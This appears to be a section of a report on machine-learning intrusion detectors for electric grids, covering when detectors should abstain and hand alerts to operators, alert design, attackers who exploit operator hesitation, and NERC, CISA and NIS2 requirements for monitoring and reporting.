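A detector that abstains passes the case to someone who can check it. Developers often make a detector abstain when the probability of its most likely label falls below a fixed threshold, such as the 60% that the Georgia Tech benchmark used. If the only labels are normal and attack, a detector with that threshold abstains only when its estimated probability of attack is between 40% and 60%.

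The costs in the worked example would require a very different rule. When the chance of attack is 10%, the detector labels the case normal with 90% confidence. But ignoring the case costs 100 on average, while a perfect check costs 4. Because a missed attack costs so much more than a check, the detector should hand over many cases that it rates as probably normal.

Abstention also requires a model to report high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, which the ordinary neural networks in Talpini and colleagues' tests did not always do. Even a model that abstains on the right cases can create too much work. The perceptron in the Georgia Tech benchmark left 2.4% of samples unlabelled. At one decision a second, staff would have about 86 cases an hour to review, unless software grouped them.

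Each alert handed to the analyst also delays the others. In the earlier example, one analyst takes ten minutes per alert on average. If three alerts arrive an hour, one extra alert delays the others by a combined 20 minutes on average. If five arrive an hour, the combined delay averages five hours. The loss assigned to a check should therefore rise as the queue grows. If it rises from 2 to 20, checking an alert with a 1% chance of attack has an expected loss of 20.2, about twice that of ignoring it.

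CISA recommends keeping operators and engineers involved in important decisions, partly because they know the context and partly because practice maintains their skills. It also advises companies to find out how often an AI system gives false positives and how that rate compares with the base rate of true positives. Without that comparison, a utility cannot tell whether people will have time to review the cases the detector sends them.

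### What to show the operator

None of the experiments on vacuity and dissonance described so far showed these measures to control-room staff, so it is unclear whether displaying them would speed up or slow down the response. An operator who learns that network evidence is missing might look for it at once. Another might treat the word "uncertain" as a reason to wait, much as operators act later when they doubt their readings. The unexplained turbine shutdown in Poland shows how readily busy staff accept an innocent explanation.

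An alert should probably translate the measures into facts and a task. For example, it could report that a breaker opened at 14:02, that the relay recorded no fault, and that the network monitor has sent nothing since 13:55. The task could be to telephone the substation by 14:06, with a note that the system will block remote logins after that. This gives the operator more to act on than "attack 50%, vacuity 0.8". CISA suggests building displays of an AI system's performance into the screens operators already use, which would spare them from watching another screen.

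Utilities could test such alerts in a training simulator. Two groups of operators would face the same faults and attacks, but one would see only probabilities while the other would also see the reasons for uncertainty. The test would measure how long operators took to choose the right action and how many needless isolations they made. Asking whether they liked the display would not be enough, because they might be reassured by an explanation that was wrong.

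### Attackers who exploit hesitation

If staff wait whenever they are unsure about an alert, an intruder can delay their response by keeping them unsure, for instance by blocking the data that would show whether the alert is real. A check that works well on ordinary false alarms may therefore fail during such an attack.

Suppose an attack is 50% likely, and a check identifies 80% of false alarms, but the intruder prevents it from confirming any real attack. If staff do nothing after an inconclusive check, every attack succeeds and the average cost is 512. If they isolate the equipment after one inconclusive check, the average cost is 22, less than half the cost of isolating at once.

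The second policy works because an inconclusive check is evidence of an attack. The check leaves all real attacks but only a fifth of false alarms unsettled, so an inconclusive result raises the chance of attack from 50% to 83%. Isolating at that point has an average loss of about 17, while checking again would have an average loss of about 19 even if that check always settled the matter. In this example, staff should check once and isolate if the result is inconclusive.

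Checking an uncertain alert needs a deadline. In the earlier example of false readings that mislead automatic generation control, relays start to disconnect customers ten minutes after the attack begins. If the detector takes two minutes to raise the alarm and staff need three minutes to isolate the source of the readings, they have at most five minutes for a check. Staff can't know exactly when an attack began, so the deadline should allow for a late alarm.

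An intruder who learns the default action may try to trigger it deliberately. With the costs above, ten needless isolations do as much harm as one missed attack. A reversible precaution that costs 5 would need 200 false triggers to do the same harm, so it is a safer default where it can contain the attack. Utilities should also limit how many substations an automatic rule can disconnect at once.

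Some attacks leave too little time for a person to respond. In one of Du and colleagues' simulations, detection came 46 seconds before the frequency reached the relays' limit. A utility facing such an attack would need to have approved an automatic precaution in advance. CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return control to conventional automation or manual operation at set thresholds. A precaution that only switches generators to ordinary local control would fit that advice better than one that lets the detector open breakers.

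### What the rules require

NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires operators of important North American grid systems to look for intruders inside their control networks, but sets no time limit for finding them. Operators must collect network data, use at least one method to detect anomalous activity, and evaluate what they find to decide on further action. The requirements are labelled "Same Day Operations and Operations Assessment", but this is an enforcement category and doesn't set a deadline for detection.

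Its successor, CIP-015-2, also covers systems outside the protected network that control or monitor electronic and physical access. FERC, the US energy regulator, considered their omission a security gap, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved CIP-015-2 on 10 August 2026 (Ampyx Cyber, *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*).

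Monitoring inside the protected networks of control centres becomes mandatory in October 2028, and at other covered sites in October 2030. The requirement extends to the added access systems in October 2029 at control centres and in October 2031 at the other sites. Low-impact systems are exempt, which would probably exclude many small wind and solar farms like those attacked in Poland.

According to NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), monitoring may be entirely passive, and companies do not have to block anything. After evaluating an anomaly, a company may escalate the case, investigate further, adjust the detector or do nothing. The document uses a 15-minute limit only to identify important systems, meaning those that could affect the grid within that time.

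NERC expects many false positives until companies have tuned their monitoring, and accepts that companies may suppress alerts during maintenance, bad weather or network failures. This reduces needless work, but it can hide an intrusion. The attacks in Poland coincided with bad weather and maintenance. Recording such alerts at a lower priority would be safer, because staff could later connect them with a stopped turbine or a lost link.

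Other parts of the standard could make checks more likely to resolve an uncertain alert. Companies must keep data on anomalous activity at least until they have finished acting on it, and must protect the data from deletion or alteration. They do not have to keep data that they consider normal, so they may still lose the first traces of a careful intruder. In *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a presentation for the regional regulator Texas RE, Georgoulis (2026) recommends workflows that link the evaluation of an alert to possible actions. Such a workflow could include a deadline and a default action, though the standard requires neither.

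CISA's guidance is voluntary, and its advice on alarms and human oversight gives no detection time. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A utility must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must indicate whether the utility suspects a malicious act, so staff can report a suspicion before they have a diagnosis. None of these periods begins until the utility becomes aware of the incident, so the deadlines do not limit how long detection can take.
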